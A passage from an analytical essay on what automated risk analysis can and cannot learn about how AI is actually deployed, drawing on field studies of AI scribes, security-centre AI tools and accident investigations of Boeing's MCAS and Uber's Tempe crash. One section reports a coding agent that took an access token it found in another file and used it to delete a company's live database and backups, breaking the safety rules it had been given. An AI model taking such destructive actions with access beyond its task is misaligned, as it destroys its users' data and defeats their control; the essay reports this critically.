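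In some organizations, nobody has described the deployment. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 126 professionals at a large Romanian hospital and found that 44% used generative AI for clinical documents at least weekly. Most of these regular users relied on ChatGPT, often for discharge summaries, and could open it in a browser without any formal decision by the hospital. Only about one in five respondents knew of any institutional guidance on such tools.

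Records can also be inaccurate. *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019) compared nine emergency physicians' notes with what observers saw them do in 180 consultations. Observers could confirm 38.5% of the body systems the physicians recorded asking about and 53.2% of the checkable ones they recorded examining. The unconfirmed examinations were mostly ones that mattered less. For patients with abdominal or urinary complaints, observers failed to confirm only 3 of 55 recorded examinations of that region, but 27 of 33 recorded examinations of the ears, nose and throat. The physicians may have been setting sensible priorities, but a tool that had only their notes, however many, would count every recorded examination as performed.

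*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* describes how nurses on English-speaking children's wards similarly met a rule that two of them must sign for each medicine. It calls the second check "performative at best". The chart has two signatures whether or not the second nurse has checked anything.

People may have good reasons to keep such things to themselves. Berdahl and colleagues told twelve physicians that their study was about how physicians took histories and examined patients. Three withdrew, citing privacy, when they learned that it was about the accuracy of their notes. An organization's official account can also be too favourable without anyone intending to deceive. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015) recounts that hospitals reported surgical checklists were standard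 practice, while a statewide survey indicated that teams used them inconsistently. An AI agent that interviewed staff for management would face the same reluctance as a human interviewer, and perhaps more.

Neither candour nor more data can supply facts that do not exist yet. The editorial *When Silence Signals Safety* warns that once software screens prescriptions, staff may start to treat the absence of an alert as confirmation that a prescription is correct. They cannot form that habit before the software arrives. Experience with a tool also seems to affect how people check it. In the Romanian survey, users who had found a clinically relevant error reported checking 74% of outputs line by line, compared with 64% among those who had not. The survey took place at a single time, so it cannot show whether finding errors led people to check more or checking more led them to find errors.

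Finally, the analysis itself can change the organization. Berdahl and colleagues concealed their purpose partly because people behave differently when they know what an observer is looking for. Other effects could last longer. Siddique expects managers who see software draft an analysis in minutes to give safety engineers less time for theirs. Flehmig and colleagues consider a ship-refuelling system with two added components, one to monitor the AI and one to check its input. The usual calculation shows a lower risk, but the extra equipment also makes the operators' job more complex, which could raise the risk. Both claims rest on reasoning rather than measurement. If they are right, acting on a report can make an accurate description of the organization out of date.

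### Three objections

A human analyst who has only the three sentences cannot tell the wards apart either, so the argument does not show that machines are inferior. Adding more analysts would not help. Siddique maintains that five experienced engineers would draw five different fault trees (diagrams of how failures combine) for the same system. Their disagreements might lengthen the list of possible hazards, but would not reveal which pharmacist signs in batches unless one of the five had worked there. Human teams often do include such a person, so a fair comparison between people and software has to give both the same facts or count the team's local knowledge as part of the human method.

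A second objection is that general knowledge of organizations can narrow the range. The Romanian users checked 70.3% of outputs on average, with a standard deviation of 17.5 percentage points. A tool could combine these figures with the assumption that a line-by-line check catches 95% of errors and that unchecked drafts go through unchanged. Its estimate would then be 2.0 errors a day reaching patients in a ward one standard deviation below the average, and 0.7 in a ward one standard deviation above. This would reduce the fourteenfold range to a threefold one, and the best single estimate would be off by a factor of about 1.7 at either end. The checking rates are individuals' own estimates from one hospital, so the calculation only illustrates how much a good base rate could help.

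General knowledge helps most with hazards that are similar across organizations and least with those that differ between them. If nurses elsewhere behave like those in the Australian hospital, a model could predict that a mandatory second check is hardly ever independent and be right about nearly every ward. But across the observational studies that Zhao and colleagues cite, the share of doses for which nurses did the required double-check ranged from roughly 50% to almost 100%, so knowing the average is a poor substitute for visiting a particular ward.

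The third objection is the most serious because it shows that the first premise is false. An AI agent with access to the hospital's systems does not have to rely on a description. It can read maintenance tickets, staff messages and software logs, and interview people. Batch signing would be obvious in the approval log, where one pharmacist might have approved forty drafts within a minute.

A defender of the argument could revise the premise so that the analysis depends only on whatever evidence reaches it, and look for two wards that match in all of that evidence. Such wards could exist. For example, two pharmacists might each keep every draft open for three minutes, one reading it and the other talking on the telephone. But the revised argument is much weaker, because the wards can differ less with each new source of evidence they must match. If the agent could establish that a ward's catch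 rate was between 90% and 95%, the number of errors reaching patients would be between 0.2 and 0.4 a day, and the agent could give a single estimate within a factor of about 1.4 of the true number.

Siddique doubts that access to information is enough. *The Competence Shadow* argues that AI's lack of operational experience, understanding of context and judgment is "not primarily an information deficit", because people acquire these by making predictions over many years and seeing what happens. That may be true of hard cases, such as deciding how far the nurses' bedside check makes up for a hurried pharmacist. It is less convincing for the two wards, where anyone who learned about the batches would know which ward to worry about. Siddique does not test the claim experimentally and leaves open whether AI systems could come close to such judgment. It would take experiments to show whether present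 models make good use of local facts when they have them.

### What is logical and what is a matter of access

Part of the limit is purely logical. No analyst, using any method, can distinguish two deployments from evidence that is the same for both. How much harm this does depends on how thin the evidence is. With only three sentences of evidence, the estimate for one of the wards had to be wrong by a factor of at least 3.7, but a hospital can provide more than three sentences.

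Time imposes another limit that a better model cannot remove. When the hospital installs the system, its staff have not yet formed the habits they will have six months later. A model might forecast those habits well, but it can't observe them, and it can't fully observe the effects of its own report before anyone has read it.

The remaining gaps come from limited access. Unwritten routines, false entries and concealed shortcuts exist on the day of the analysis, and somebody on the ward usually knows about them. Finding them takes permission to read the logs, time to watch the work, and enough trust that people will talk. The hospital could use the approval log that day to identify the ward that signs approvals in batches, but it would have to check the log again in the sixth month to catch a careful pharmacist who begins to skim then.

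## Field studies of AI systems in use

A few research teams have had the access, time and trust to learn what written descriptions of AI deployments leave out. To see how people used AI systems, they have stood in examination rooms, worked shifts as security analysts and watched programmers at their desks. Their reports are the most direct evidence of these omissions.

### Work that keeps the system usable

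Thailand's health ministry wanted to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, but the country had only about 200 retinal specialists for some 4.5 million patients. Google equipped eleven clinics with a deep-learning system to check nurses' photographs of patients' eyes for the disease. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed the nurses. The system rejected photographs below a set quality, which the clinics often could not meet, and it rejected about a fifth of the images in the first six months. According to NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*, the study lasted eight months, and the problems included poor lighting, network delays and hardship for patients.

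The quality threshold is meant to prevent guessing, but in a badly lit clinic it also sent people to a specialist whether or not their eyes were diseased, and anyone who could not make the journey could go without a diagnosis. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a trial with 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites between December 2018 and March 2020, found an accuracy of 94.7% for sight-threatening disease, with specialists re-reading every image. That is a good result, but it does not show whether the patients the system referred ever reached a specialist.

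Nurses at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina used Sepsis Watch, a system that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They monitored the scores and telephoned emergency doctors about high-risk patients. In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins (2020) found that the nurses had taken on work that nobody had planned. They timed their calls to avoid interrupting, read the patient's record first, and found tactful ways to suggest a diagnosis to a doctor, which reversed the usual roles. A fair summary of the design, such as "the system alerts the emergency doctor", would omit this work. A hospital that replaced the calls with automatic messages might lose a safeguard it didn't know it had.

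Sarah Fox and colleagues use the term *patchwork* for the human work that fills the gap between what an AI system is supposed to do and what it does. For *Patchwork*, they observed and interviewed workers at two American sites of waste labour, where staff continually calibrated, troubleshot and repaired the machines. The grant record on Grantome lists the planned sites as Pittsburgh's airport, which had floor-cleaning robots, and a recycling plant in Austin with AI sorting. Kang and Fox (2022) spent nearly two years on fieldwork with the airport's janitors.

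Patchwork matters to a risk analysis because any performance figure from a site where it happens reflects the work of both the machine and the worker. If a manager reads that the robots clean the floors well and cuts the janitors' hours, the manager removes some of the work that produced that result.

### Two security operations centers

The longest recent studies come from security operations centers, where analysts investigate alerts about possible break-ins to an organization's computers. For *Non-Disruptive Disruption* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, presented at a workshop in February 2026), two graduate students joined a multinational company's center for six months. Everyone worked remotely, so the students spent the first month observing through video meetings and shared screens. After that, they handled alerts themselves. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology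 Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026), evidently about the same fieldwork, reports 18 participants, including the head of information security.

The students found informal practices and undocumented workarounds that differed from the prescribed procedures. For example, analysts had to search the company's logs in a proprietary query language. When they couldn't write a good enough query in reasonable time, they asked the affected employee what had happened. Replies could be slow, and analysts sometimes had to lock the account of someone who had done nothing wrong. A written procedure that lists only the log search omits this workaround and the problems it caused.

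The supplier's documentation also described three states for the small programs that report each computer's activity to the security platform, "active", "stale" and "not reporting". The logs did not contain these states, so the students had to write code to work them out, and then search separate databases for the owner of each silent computer. An analyst who relied on the documentation might assume that the company could immediately see which computers were unmonitored.

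The team also built language-model tools, including one that drafted queries. Its first version relied mostly on the supplier's published examples and worked poorly. It improved when analysts contributed examples from their own investigations, but they had never written down most of the procedures they used, and doing so interrupted their work. The task became a priority only after the director made it a requirement. Supplying a tool with local knowledge therefore takes time that busy staff may not give unless a manager insists.

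A second tool was supposed to find silent computers automatically. The company's AI governance team had not approved a model that called internal systems, and did not do so after further talks, so analysts fed the tool information by hand. A risk analysis of the planned automatic version would have covered a deployment that did not exist.

Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) had longer access to a different center, at a large American university, for *It is Not Yet Another Tool*. Two doctoral students worked there as analysts for about 14 months and built an AI "companion" that gathers evidence on an alert and drafts a report. Other analysts could use it during the last four months. The team compared the companion's drafts with the reports analysts filed on 108 alerts.

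Analysts kept some or all of the companion's draft text in 91% of cases but agreed with its verdict in only 67%. The companion labeled 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 involved a connection to a "tunnel" service, which makes a private computer reachable from the internet. The analysts knew that university students routinely set up such tunnels, but the companion had no tool for finding this out.

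This is a concrete example of context blindness. The same alert at a bank might deserve immediate investigation. The companion ran on fairly small models inside the university, but a stronger model with the same evidence still could not have determined how common tunnels were on that network. Past reports would probably help by showing how often analysts had closed tunnel alerts as harmless, although they would not show whether the analysts had been right.

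The reports could also mislead a later reader. On 26 of the 108 alerts, analysts deleted the companion's stated uncertainty before filing. They deleted its recommended action on 34 alerts and never added one of their own. Many of these deletions were probably sensible, and in two cases someone had already taken the action. But an intruder could also use a tunnel, and the filed report would not show that the companion had been unsure.

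### What an AI scribe does not hear

AI scribes record a consultation and draft the clinical note. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* (Huang, Jelich et al., 2026) studied 17 family doctors in and around Toronto in autumn 2024. The researchers shadowed five for up to four hours each, and the other twelve demonstrated their usual routine on a screen. Most of the findings come from the interviews that followed.

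Fourteen of the doctors described notes that lacked something the doctor and patient had both understood without saying it. One doctor talked with a patient who had metastatic cancer about weight loss, nutrition and blood pressure, and the note did not mention the cancer. Patients also point and say "it hurts here", so doctors learned to name the body part aloud. Doctors kept some things from the scribe on purpose. One told a patient that a lump needed further investigation, and only afterwards added to the note that it was large, fixed to the chest and worrying.

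An AI scribe can also remove a safeguard that nobody designed. One doctor used to notice while typing that a note looked too short, and realize that there were more questions to ask. The doctor lost that reminder when the scribe took over the writing. Five of the 17 said they remembered patients less well, and the doctor's memory is the main check on the draft. A hospital could accurately say that "the doctor reviews every note" and miss that the doctor now reviews them less effectively.

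*The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe* (Cresswell, 2026) evaluated a pilot in the English Midlands between May and September 2025. Researchers interviewed 45 people, including managers and suppliers, and watched 16 hours of consultations at two general practices and two hospital clinics. Clinicians found they had to speak their reasoning aloud for the scribe to record it. One said this made them "a bit more robotic", and an observer noted the same manner in a hospital clinic.

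The pilot also moved work from one group to another. Clinicians and medical secretaries cut surplus detail from the drafts and restored what was missing, such as doses, which took much of the time the scribe was meant to save. One general practitioner needed five minutes to read what had happened at the last visit, compared with 20 seconds for their own brief notes. If managers had measured only how long doctors spent typing during consultations, they would have recorded a success.

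The National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025) summarizes a workshop at which Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, described a call center that automated its easy calls. The staff then had only difficult calls, with no respite between them, and became more stressed. This example is second-hand and has no figures. But the hazard came from the work left to the staff, so it would have been the same even if the software had handled every easy call perfectly.

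### Whether anyone still checks

Most descriptions of AI deployments include a person who reviews the output. Observers have therefore wanted to know what the review involves, especially in software teams, where *coding agents* now write and change programs on a developer's instructions.

Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, watched ten experienced developers use GitHub Copilot on a program that was new to them. The kinds of developer who most often asked the agent to check its own work spent the least time testing it themselves. One participant could not explain their own solution, although it passed most of the tests. The result shows that "the developer had the code tested" can refer to quite different amounts of human attention. It does not show that delegated checks are worse, and ten people are too few to establish a pattern.

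Other observational studies are more reassuring. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) combined a survey with observation of 13 experienced developers working on their own tasks, and its title states its conclusion. For *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), researchers watched 19 developers for 40 minutes each and asked them to draw how they supervise their agents. But people who volunteer, choose the task and have a researcher beside them are likely to supervise with some care.

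Deadlines may change how carefully developers review code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a software company with several hundred engineers through the two years around a "2×" mandate for AI coding, and finds that human review became the bottleneck. The data come from the company's records, so they can't show what reviewers skipped to keep up. The developers in the short sessions had no queue of changes to review. Learning how a careful reviewer handles thirty waiting changes would require observing one at work, which none of these studies did.

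The university's security analysts distrusted the companion at first and hardly used it while it reported its evidence as text, since a language model can invent text. The researchers then had it attach screenshots of the web pages it had consulted. The share of all alerts on which analysts used it rose from almost nothing in the first four weeks to 48% in the last four. Screenshots are an improvement because an analyst can confirm a result without repeating the search.

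Banstola and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring, along with the errors that analysts caught. In one case the companion named a suspicious web domain that appeared nowhere in the evidence, and an analyst discovered this by asking where the domain came from. However, nobody independently reinvestigated the alerts, so the number of errors that analysts missed is unknown. Analysts sent the companion a follow-up message on only 17 of the 108 alerts. They kept at least some of its screenshots in their reports on 90% of the alerts for which it supplied them, but that doesn't show whether anyone studied the screenshots. By the end, one analyst no longer worked on alerts without the companion.

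### Unwritten rules about when not to use it

People who work with an AI system for a while also develop rules about when to leave it off or disregard it. Some Toronto doctors did not mention the scribe when they expected it to add to a patient's stress, though no policy required this. The rule protects patients, but it also means that the scribe's performance record comes from the easier conversations.

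The official product in the English pilot was a scribe that the supplier had built into the patient record. Many clinicians in the area were already using separate scribes informally and pasting the text into the record, and some general practice staff stopped using the official one before the pilot ended. A list of approved software would not have reliably shown which AI systems were producing patients' notes.

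Whether workarounds become known depends partly on office politics. *Making AI Functional with Workarounds* (2025), one insider's account of generative AI in their own organization, treats workarounds as a useful kind of innovation. It leaves open what leads colleagues to share or hide them. One person's experience can't settle that, but an insider may see workarounds that an outside observer would never hear about.

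### What watching cannot show

Researchers can study only the organizations that let them in. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) drew on 17 developers, and confidentiality agreements made people at other firms reluctant to take part. At the university, managers chose which analysts were experienced enough to use the companion, and three of those analysts handled 100 of the 108 alerts. Both security teams built the tools they were evaluating. Organizations that welcome observers for months are probably better run than average, so these studies may understate how far practice departs from procedure elsewhere.

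Field researchers have to stay out of some situations. In Toronto, the researchers left the room whenever a patient declined or the doctor decided against using the scribe, so they know about the rule for sensitive appointments mainly from doctors. Members of the public at the University of Oxford's *Public Workshops to develop Research into Ambient Scribes in General Practice* wondered whether people with personal conditions would refuse to be observed. People who agree to be observed may act differently when watched. Participants at the National Academies' workshop heard about surgical trainees who performed unnaturally because they feared that an AI training system would record their mistakes. Working alongside people for months, as the security researchers did, should reduce this effect, but nobody measured by how much.

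A small field study can easily miss rare but dangerous errors. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, observers timed nine clinicians through 169 consultations, 78 of them with a scribe. If a scribe made a dangerous error once in a thousand consultations, the chance of seeing none in 78 would be 0.999⁷⁸, or about 92%. Yet a hospital that used the scribe in 500 consultations a day would have one such error every two days on average. University of Edinburgh researchers reviewed 27 papers and found that evidence on the risks of scribes was limited compared with the pace of adoption, according to Medical Economics' *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026).

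The most important gap for judging automated risk analysis is that none of these research teams appears to have compared its findings with a hazard list drawn up beforehand. Banstola and colleagues compared an AI system's drafts with people's final reports, but those drafts concerned individual alerts, not the hazards of the deployment. A rough comparison is possible after the fact, by setting each finding beside a warning that someone could have written without a visit:

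| Study | Warning that needs no visit | What the researchers learned on site |
|---|---|---|
| Beede and colleagues | Poor images may reduce performance | Clinics could not meet the quality threshold, so patients faced extra journeys |
| Hahn and colleagues | Staff may bypass procedures | Analysts question employees when a query takes too long to write |
| Banstola and colleagues | The system may lack local context | Tunnels are ordinary on this network, and reports omit the system's doubts |
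| Huang and colleagues | The scribe may omit relevant facts | Doctors and patients leave serious diagnoses unspoken, and doctors lose the cue of a short note |
| Cresswell | Staff may need to correct drafts | Corrections by clinicians and secretaries use up much of the time saved |

A language model could easily produce a general version of most of these findings. On this evidence, observers add fewer new categories of hazard than one might expect. They mainly establish which hazards are present, who is containing them, and what that takes. The most likely exceptions are safeguards that the AI system removes by accident, such as the short note, because an analyst has little reason to list a habit that nobody thought of as a safeguard.

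The comparison favors the automated tool, because it is easy to write the right warning once one knows what the observers found. In a fair test, researchers would have a tool list the risks from a description of the deployment, seal the list, and then send observers who had not seen it. They could not simply reuse the published studies, because a current model may have been trained on them.

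## Accident investigations compared with the risk analyses before them

Accident investigators sometimes have a safety analysis completed before the accident, which the field researchers lacked, and can compare its assumptions with what happened. Boeing's analysis of its 737 MAX airliner is a well-documented example. Uber had done little formal analysis of the self-driving car it was testing in Arizona, and PocketOS, a small software company, appears to have published no analysis of the coding agent that deleted its database. Both companies still relied on assumptions about what would prevent harm. None of the published accounts mentions an automated hazard analysis, so the cases show how people went wrong, and whether a tool would have done better can only be inferred.

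### Boeing's rating of MCAS

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and these tended to push the nose up in some flight conditions. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabilizer on the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the wing's angle to the oncoming air. If that sensor read too high, MCAS pushed the nose down when it should not have, and did so again five seconds after the pilots corrected it. This happened on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

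The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) compared the flights with Boeing's safety assessment in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). It found that Boeing had identified unintended operation of MCAS as a hazard and rated it "major", which implies reduced control or extra work for the crew and is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". Such a rating determines how reliable the equipment has to be and what procedures and training pilots need. Boeing expected pilots to notice the stabilizer moving, correct it with the ordinary controls, and follow the runaway stabilizer procedure if the movement continued.

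Boeing also assumed that they would do so quickly. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by specialists from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA and nine other aviation authorities, explains that the company allowed four seconds, one to recognize the fault and three to react. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees a second, so in four seconds the stabilizer would move 1.08 degrees, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome.

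The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault to expect. The reviewers found no studies supporting the figure, and a NASA study had found that airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event. The first unwanted movement lasted ten seconds on one accident flight and nine on the other, long enough to move the stabilizer by about two and a half degrees.

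The Lion Air crew corrected that first movement, but later in the flight MCAS moved the stabilizer more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew did not fully correct the last few. Boeing had judged repeated activation no worse than a single activation because it assumed the crew would return the aircraft to balance each time. The FAA (2021) put the reliance on one sensor and the repeated commands first among the issues Boeing had to address before the aircraft could return to service.

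Boeing tested its expectations about pilots in a flight simulator by moving the simulated stabilizer as MCAS would and having pilots assess the result. But it did not simulate the false sensor reading that could cause the movement. On the real flights, the false reading also made the captain's control column shake, which warns of a stall, and set off alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews therefore had several problems to diagnose instead of one, and no indication of which mattered most. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts could affect pilots' responses.

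Boeing first designed MCAS for high speeds, then decided in March 2016 to revise it for low speeds as well. Christopher Hart, who chaired the Joint Authorities Technical Review, wrote that it had evolved from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system". The NTSB notes that pilots tried the new version in a simulator and that Boeing kept the rating. This repeat evaluation apparently still left out the extra alerts. The joint review found that Boeing never updated its written safety assessment after adding the low-speed settings.

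### Errors in the analysis and in the organization

A critical reader with the right documents could have found some of these errors, such as the unsupported reaction time and the missing alerts, without knowing what Boeing was like as a workplace. Another error came from a shortcut. In its study of combined failures, Boeing examined a case in which one angle sensor stopped working and the other gave a false reading. It had already rated that case catastrophic, so it did not update the study after adding MCAS. The study never covered a single false reading on its own, which was the failure that occurred on both accident flights.

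Other problems came from the organizations, and a technical description of MCAS would not have included them. Boeing's unit that approved work on the FAA's behalf had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers. The FAA at first kept control of the MCAS safety documents but later delegated them to Boeing. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing engineers who held this delegated authority, and found internal procedures that hindered them from talking directly to the FAA's engineers. MCAS was also removed from the draft manual for flight crews, so the FAA board that assessed training needs was not fully aware of it.

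The outdated safety assessment belongs in both groups. It was wrong, and it stayed wrong because Boeing considered high speed the critical case and the FAA did not know enough about MCAS to object. The certification rules made this easier by concentrating on what had changed since the previous 737 and whatever those changes affected. The angle sensors had not changed, so they received little attention, although MCAS had made a false reading from them much more dangerous. An automated analysis could miss the same kind of danger if it were given a description of only the new parts of a system.

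The reviewers also judged Boeing's report templates insufficient to make its teams' analyses uniform. They noted a perception that the hazard assessments recorded a design that engineers had already settled, when the assessments should have influenced it. An organization that runs an automated analysis after choosing a product could easily use the result in the same way.

Boeing assumed that MAX pilots would have experience of the previous 737. But some airlines, including Air Canada, bought the MAX as their first 737, and the first officer on the Ethiopian flight had gone straight to the MAX. This is close to context blindness, because a single safety assessment had to cover crews with quite different experience.

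### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo controlled by Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was crossing away from a crosswalk. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did:

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | What it predicted or did |
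|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Did not place her in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Treated her as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then alternately vehicle and unknown object | Predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Predicted that she would stay still, then that she would travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Placed her partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her |
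| 1.2 | Bicycle | Detected an emergency and withheld braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually |

The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 39 miles an hour.

The software detected the woman in good time but never classified her as a pedestrian. Whenever it changed an object's classification, it discarded the object's previous positions, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was moving across the road. Uber had also not designed it to expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk. Uber had built in the one-second delay before braking because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. By the end of that second, the hardest braking Uber allowed could not have prevented the collision. In that case, Uber's design called for the car to slow gradually,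 not to brake hard just to soften the impact.

The design relied on the operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. Uber told operators to keep their hands hovering above the wheel and a foot above the brake. But this operator's phone was streaming a television show, and the operator looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The operator told investigators about using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no such use, so an interview alone would have given them a different account.

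The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was controlling the car. This was because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and there was no way to prioritize conflicting commands to the brakes. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the pedestrian moved. Its automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 miles an hour in the other three.

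Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulations assumed ideal sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, re-created the crash on a closed course with a moving dummy and found that the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. After the crash, Uber changed its radars' frequency, worked out with Volvo which braking commands should take priority, and left Volvo's system on. The companies could therefore solve the technical conflict.

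Until autumn 2017, each test car carried a second person to record unusual events. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording simpler, and removed the second person so it could run more cars. A camera filmed the remaining operator, but managers seldom watched the footage, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones. Since managers looked mainly after complaints, this number is a poor guide to how many operators broke the rule.

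The NTSB found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed recordings of the operator involved in the crash, who had completed the route 73 times and received a reward for good performance. The division that ran the tests had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department. It also had no manager dedicated to assessing the risks of testing on public roads; the head of operations did this while also running the operation.

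Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, offers a way to sort such findings. The framework has five sources of risk: structural, organizational, technological, epistemic and cultural. Macrae (2024), in *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, extends it to AI in health care. With the five headings taken in their ordinary senses, the NTSB's findings on Tempe could fall under them like this:

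| Source of risk | Finding about Tempe |
|---|---|
| Structural | Arizona had no safety-focused approval process for test cars, and federal regulators left safety self-assessments voluntary |
| Organizational | Uber removed the second operator and had no safety department |
| Technological | The software discarded earlier positions, and Volvo's braking was off |
| Epistemic | Uber trained operators to expect jaywalkers but did not build the same expectation into the software |
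| Cultural | Uber applied some of its safety policies, such as drug testing, only sporadically |

Someone else might sort a few of these findings differently, since managers' failure to watch the recordings could be organizational, epistemic or cultural. The framework is still useful for judging an automated tool, because a description of the car and its software would cover only the technological findings. The epistemic finding shows that one department can know about a hazard that another overlooks. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalking pedestrians, and Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

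### The deleted database

Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted a first-hand account on X the next day as lifeof_jer, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He wrote that a single command to Railway, the company's hosting provider, had deleted the database and all the backups of its storage volume in nine seconds.

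According to Gizmochina, the agent was working in a test environment when it encountered a mismatch in account credentials. It searched the company's code, found an access token in a separate file, and used the token to delete a storage volume that belonged to the live system.

TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (2026) reports that Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. Railway accepted the command without asking for confirmation, and it kept the backups on the same volume as the live data. Its tokens had permissions broad enough to let the agent reach the live environment from the test one. PocketOS had apparently assumed that a mistake in testing could not damage live data, and that its backups would survive if it did.

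The agent afterwards wrote a "confession" listing the safety rules it had broken. This shows that the agent had rules against what it did, but it is weak evidence of why the agent broke them. A language model asked to explain an action writes a plausible explanation that may not match what caused the action. The record of the agent's commands and the token's permissions are better evidence.

No independent body appears to have investigated the deletion. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) is an entry in a database of AI incidents, and its summary was written by AI. It attributes the deletion to the agent's misinterpretation of a routine task and reports significant data loss. Three days later, Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026) reported that Crane and the provider said the data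 had been restored.

Most of what is publicly known about the causes therefore comes from a customer who was criticizing two suppliers. Crane may well be right, since the technical claims are specific and Railway could contest them. But an investigator would also want to know the facts about the company that an outsider is least likely to learn: why the token was in that file, who knew what it could do, and whether anyone at PocketOS had ever practised restoring a backup.

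### What could have revealed these hazards

For each important factor, one can ask whether a generic list could have named it and where an analyst would have had to look for the particular fact:

| Factor | Could a generic list have named it? | Where was the particular fact? |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple alerts disrupt pilots' response to MCAS | Yes | Nowhere, until someone tested pilots with the false sensor reading |
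| Boeing extends MCAS without updating the safety assessment | Yes, as a general warning about changes | In the software revisions and the assessment |
| Boeing's approving engineers are under pressure | Yes | Mainly in what the engineers said |
| Uber's software does not expect jaywalkers | Yes | In the software's design and the operators' training |
| Volvo's automatic braking is off | Yes, if the list covered disabled safeguards | In the design of the test car |
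| One operator has to do two people's work | Yes | In Uber's operating procedures |
| The operator watches a phone | Yes | In recordings that nobody had reviewed |
| Managers seldom check the recordings | Yes | With the managers, since Uber recorded only the violations they found |
| PocketOS's agent can delete live data | Yes | In the token's permissions |
| PocketOS's backups share a volume with the live data | Yes | Probably in the storage settings |

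A generic list of hazards could have included nearly everything, but it would have added little to what Boeing and Uber already knew. Boeing's own list included the hazard that caused both crashes, so an evaluator who measured only recall would count it as found. But Boeing rated that hazard incorrectly, and the rating depended on what pilots would do. Uber already prohibited phones and had caught 18 operators using them. A warning that operators might be distracted would have been correct, but Uber needed to know how often they were distracted and whether anyone was checking.

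Most of the particular facts were in documents, settings or recordings. That makes them easier for automated analysis to find than the nurses' bedside check in the invented hospital ward, which nobody had written down. A tool with enough access could have compared Boeing's software revisions with its safety assessment, or Uber's training material with its software. Software is well suited to such comparisons, which are tedious for people. But the tool would have needed far more than a product description. Even the FAA received only a summary of Boeing's hazard assessment, while important assumptions stayed in internal documents.

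The pilots' response was different because predicting it required an experiment. No document contained the answer, and an observer in the cockpit on ordinary flights would almost certainly never have seen the fault. A good analyst, human or automated, could have noticed that Boeing was simulating a stabilizer movement without the false sensor reading that would cause it, asked what else that reading would do, and proposed the right test. Somebody would still have had to run the test with pilots who did not know what was coming.

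Being there in person mattered most for finding out about the pressure on Boeing's engineers and the behaviour of Uber's operator. The FAA office interviewed the engineers and required Boeing to correct the problem. An inspector who rode along with Uber's operator would probably have seen an attentive person with no phone in sight, but a colleague who shared the car every night would have had a better chance of noticing the phone use. When Uber removed the second operator, it lost the person most likely to know how the first one worked, as well as someone else to watch the road.

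### Limits of accident evidence

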